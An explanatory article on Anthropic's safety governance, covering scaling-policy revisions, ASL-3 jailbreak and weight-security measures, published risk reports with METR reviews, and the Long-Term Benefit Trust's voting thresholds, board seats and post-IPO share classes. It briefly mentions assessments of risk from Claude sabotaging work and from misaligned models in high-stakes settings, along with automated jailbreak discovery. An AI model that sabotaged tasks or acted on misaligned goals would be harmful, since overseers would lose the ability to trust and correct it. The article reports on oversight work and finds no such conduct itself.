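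Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, so he is defending his own work, but his account of ASL-3 is mixed. He is most positive about resistance to jailbreaks. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so robust to them, for certain chemical and biological uses, without something very like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate to run the new filters cheaply, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and make sure that partners used the same protections. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

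He considers the effect on security mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff faster and worked hard to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to copy. But he worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

Karnofsky also reports that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others believed that Anthropic was not trying to stop sophisticated insiders. Until version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened the exclusion, which made the standard clearer and settled on the reading that was easier to meet. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that standard even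 without the limits on outgoing data.

Karnofsky's best argument against precise thresholds is about incentives. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. Outsiders can do little to confirm this, and the same pressure is a reason to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are on track.

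### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

In version 3.0, Anthropic relied much less on required safeguards and more on required publications. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility its "fundamental design principle". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model on the market and some that only staff use, estimate the remaining risk from each threat, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic may redact the public version but must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

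A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for safety work. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments" but public goals that it will openly grade itself against. Some are quite exact. One was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic announced that it had reached this goal on October 6, 2026, based on its own comparison of an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

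A risk report must have an outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though this check does not cover whether its judgments were sound.

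METR has done most of the published reviewing. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised this report before version 3.0. In May, METR reviewed the first risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR also published an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

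The second risk report, published on August 14, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, noted that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* said that Anthropic also disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off, and that it downgraded its February verdict. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, since Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to. His praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic can also report only the failures it has noticed, and in February it had not noticed the filter gap.

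METR reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a power it would not have over a compulsory review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

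In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees', and METR is to publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Two years earlier, Hatfield-Dodds did not know of anyone who could do such work.

Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, and it is unclear whether the company will have to submit it to outside review. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research but that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably had not. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without yet having a "highly capable" model that makes a review compulsory.

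## Could the trust act against investors?

LessWrong readers asked in 2023 what the trust could do besides elect directors, and when investors could override it. Another complaint was that the first trustees came from one funding network. This had some basis, since Shah had been a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Robinson ran Effective Ventures, both part of the effective altruism movement. But a shared background in charity work gave the trustees no special reason to side with investors.

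Most of the trust's other powers are rights to advance notice of decisions. From July 2024, the company's charter required that the trust get five days' notice before anyone sold or transferred stock carrying half the votes or more. By 2026, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user.

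The trustees cannot stop such a transfer themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and elect and remove directors, so the trust's strength depends largely on what those directors are willing to do.

### Stein-Perlman's argument

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not said how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to overrule the trustees through the failsafe. If Amazon and Google held much of the stock, a few profit-motivated investors might easily reach that threshold. The company and some long-standing stockholders could also "enforce" the trust, and he did not know what that meant. The answer was presumably in the Trust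 Agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

He added that stockholders might never have to use these powers, because trustees who knew about them might avoid a confrontation. Publishing a percentage would have very little downside for Anthropic, so he could think of no reason to keep it secret except that the details were weak. He did not want the trust to be as powerful as possible, and accepted that someone might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

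One commenter thought calling the trust "powerless" was a huge overstatement, since a power with legal and political limits is still a power. The commenter would use the word only if investors could trivially stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance that they could below 5%. Another reader thought people should assign at least a 10% chance to the trust being powerless.

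They tested the word on OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The first commenter noted that the odds of his return on prediction markets had at times been well below 50%, so a slightly different dismissal might have worked. Someone replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that the board might have been bound to fail for reasons traders could not see, such as the strength of Microsoft's position. The reply is right about the markets but does not show that the board was bound to fail.

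A commenter suggested a more charitable explanation for the secrecy: the trust might be strong, and Anthropic might be hiding the details to avoid worrying investors after the turmoil at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman allowed that this was possible, but said that the company sometimes boasted of the trust's independence and that he had never heard anyone there give this reason. The commenter also expected the major investors to know the terms already. If so, secrecy would do little to reassure them, though it might still help Anthropic avoid a public argument.

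A reader replying to Stein-Perlman argued that Amazon and Google must have more power than the trust, because they would hardly put billions into a company that might pause for months or years. But the two companies may have thought a long pause was unlikely. Another reader believed that employees and executives held far more practical power than the board.

### The thresholds

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in June 2024 gave the missing percentages. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust's rights either group by group or in a single vote of all voting stock. The trust's own shares did not count.

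| How stockholders vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group, with every group agreeing | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| All together | 75% of the votes | 85% of the votes |

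The trust would gain the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or on May 24, 2027, whichever came first. It gained the right in November 2024, and the higher thresholds applied a year later.

The group vote gave the founders a veto. If seven founders held equal amounts of the stock, any two could have used the veto from November 2025, because the other five would hold only 71%. Investors could bypass the founders only by winning 85% of all votes, which was impossible if the founders held more than 15% and voted together. The charter therefore protected the trust much better from investors alone than from investors and founders acting together.

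A change to the trust's rights also needed the support of at least 75% of the board, which means four directors on a board of five or six on a board of seven. On either board, two directors can block a change by withholding their support. A trust-elected majority, which would be at least three of five directors or four of seven, can therefore block any such change if it votes together.

One director cannot block the change on a full board of five, because the other four can pass it. In June 2024 the trust had elected only one director. It did not yet have the right to elect a majority, but when it gained that right, it did not fill seats that would have protected it.

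This protection also covers only the charter. Stein-Perlman suspected that most of the stockholders' power over the trust came from the Trust Agreement, where the board's 75% vote might not apply. More than two years later, loops examined a newer version of the charter and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. The trust's special stock could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any way for stockholders to dismantle the trust had to be in the Trust Agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might even specify whom the trust must appoint.

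Stein-Perlman became less worried about two points after his June post. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that the power to enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. This makes sense, because a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could take a bad trustee to court, so someone else needs that power. He had not verified the explanation and remained somewhat suspicious. He also tried to work out who held which shares, and tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable", although public information was not sufficient to be sure.

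He continued to ask Anthropic to announce major changes to the trust promptly and to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any big concerns. He was also troubled that the trust was not filling its own vacancies.

### Empty seats

Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust had replaced neither by June. It was also slow to choose its first director. Anthropic had planned for an election in the fall of 2023 but did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024.

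In his review, Greenblatt doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check on the company. It had appointed one director when it could have appointed three of the five, and it was down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. He expected the trustees to be thoughtful about sharing the benefits of AI widely, but did not think this meant they could judge Anthropic's safety decisions. He wanted two more trustees with expertise in AI safety, or at least in security, and an independent staff that included lawyers. He also proposed having an independent-minded employee bring the trustees information unfiltered by the chief executive or the board.

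Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told a reporter that even directors chosen by the trust have legal duties to stockholders. From this, the reporter wrote that they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. Greenblatt disputed this account, replying that if it was true, the trust had very little power, because a board's main power is its ability to fire the chief executive.

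But he thought it was probably false. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so in his view its directors could fire the chief executive even if they openly expected stockholders to lose a lot. The directors would win in court if they had used a reasonable process to consider the stockholders' interests and decided that the public interest outweighed them.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example that supports Greenblatt. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern. But the law also lets such directors favor profit, and experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit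 to society. The directors can probably remove the chief executive for the public's sake, but nobody outside the company can force them to.

### A majority, briefly

The trust eventually used its right to elect a majority of the board. It chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in 2026. It added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026. With Kreps, they held four of the seven seats. The trust reached this majority well within the four years Anthropic had promised in 2023, but almost a year and a half after it first had the right to one.

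The trust's majority lasted until May, when Kreps resigned, and the trust had not filled his seat by October 7. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Amodei, as chief executive, can break a tie unless he has a conflict himself. The trust's directors could still block a change to the charter, but they could not outvote the other three on ordinary business.

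The trust itself changed almost completely. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, but was no longer a trustee in late October. The members then were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, still the chair and the only one left of the first five
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute
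- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, and whose appointment Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported on October 21

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the fifth seat was empty. The complaint about a single funding network hardly applies to the four trustees, but Greenblatt's complaint about expertise largely does. Stubbs has technical ability, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

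There is little public evidence that the trust has changed any decision. It has appointed directors, and it contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic's board had to consult the trust about the February 2026 policy change, which went ahead. The trustees may have had some influence in private, and a director who knows they can remove him may take their views into account without hearing from them. But they have not visibly opposed the company or its investors, so nobody knows what would happen if they did.

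### After the stock market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and redistributed its stockholders' votes. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, the company set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
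| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, and Anthropic cannot dilute its 50.1% by issuing more stock. The share also decides the election of every director the trust does not choose. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders control the share. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes split the same way as those of the Class A stockholders.

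The trust also holds a single share, which has no expiry date. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the entire board. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock had elected a director of their own. Stein-Perlman had worried about Amazon and Google, but their Class N stock has no ordinary vote, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Outside investors now have much less power to vote against the trust than anyone could establish in 2023.

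Investors may still have influence through money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which a long pause would presumably make harder to meet. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's estimate that it kept about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private sale. That money makes any single backer less important, but Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count. Directors who favored a long pause would have to consider how the company would pay for it.

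The main threat to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries a vote on specified protections. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Under the 2024 charter, the founders would have needed investors' support to change the trust's rights, but on Mowshowitz's reading they now need employees' support instead.

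The trust is in a stronger position against an investor who wants faster returns than it would be if its directors wanted to restrain the founders, for example by removing Amodei. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned, and Anthropic's employees might side with their founders in the same way. The founders are also large investors. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If they keep their pledges to give away 80% of their stock, each would still have about $4 billion. The trust exists so that the public does not have to rely on the founders caring more about the mission than about the money, though they may well do so.

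The Trust Agreement was still secret shortly before the filing. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. loops had hoped Anthropic would publish the agreement as part of the listing.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's stock no longer exists or belongs to someone who isn't committed to the mission. It wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

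The founders' control could end before the trust's. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.
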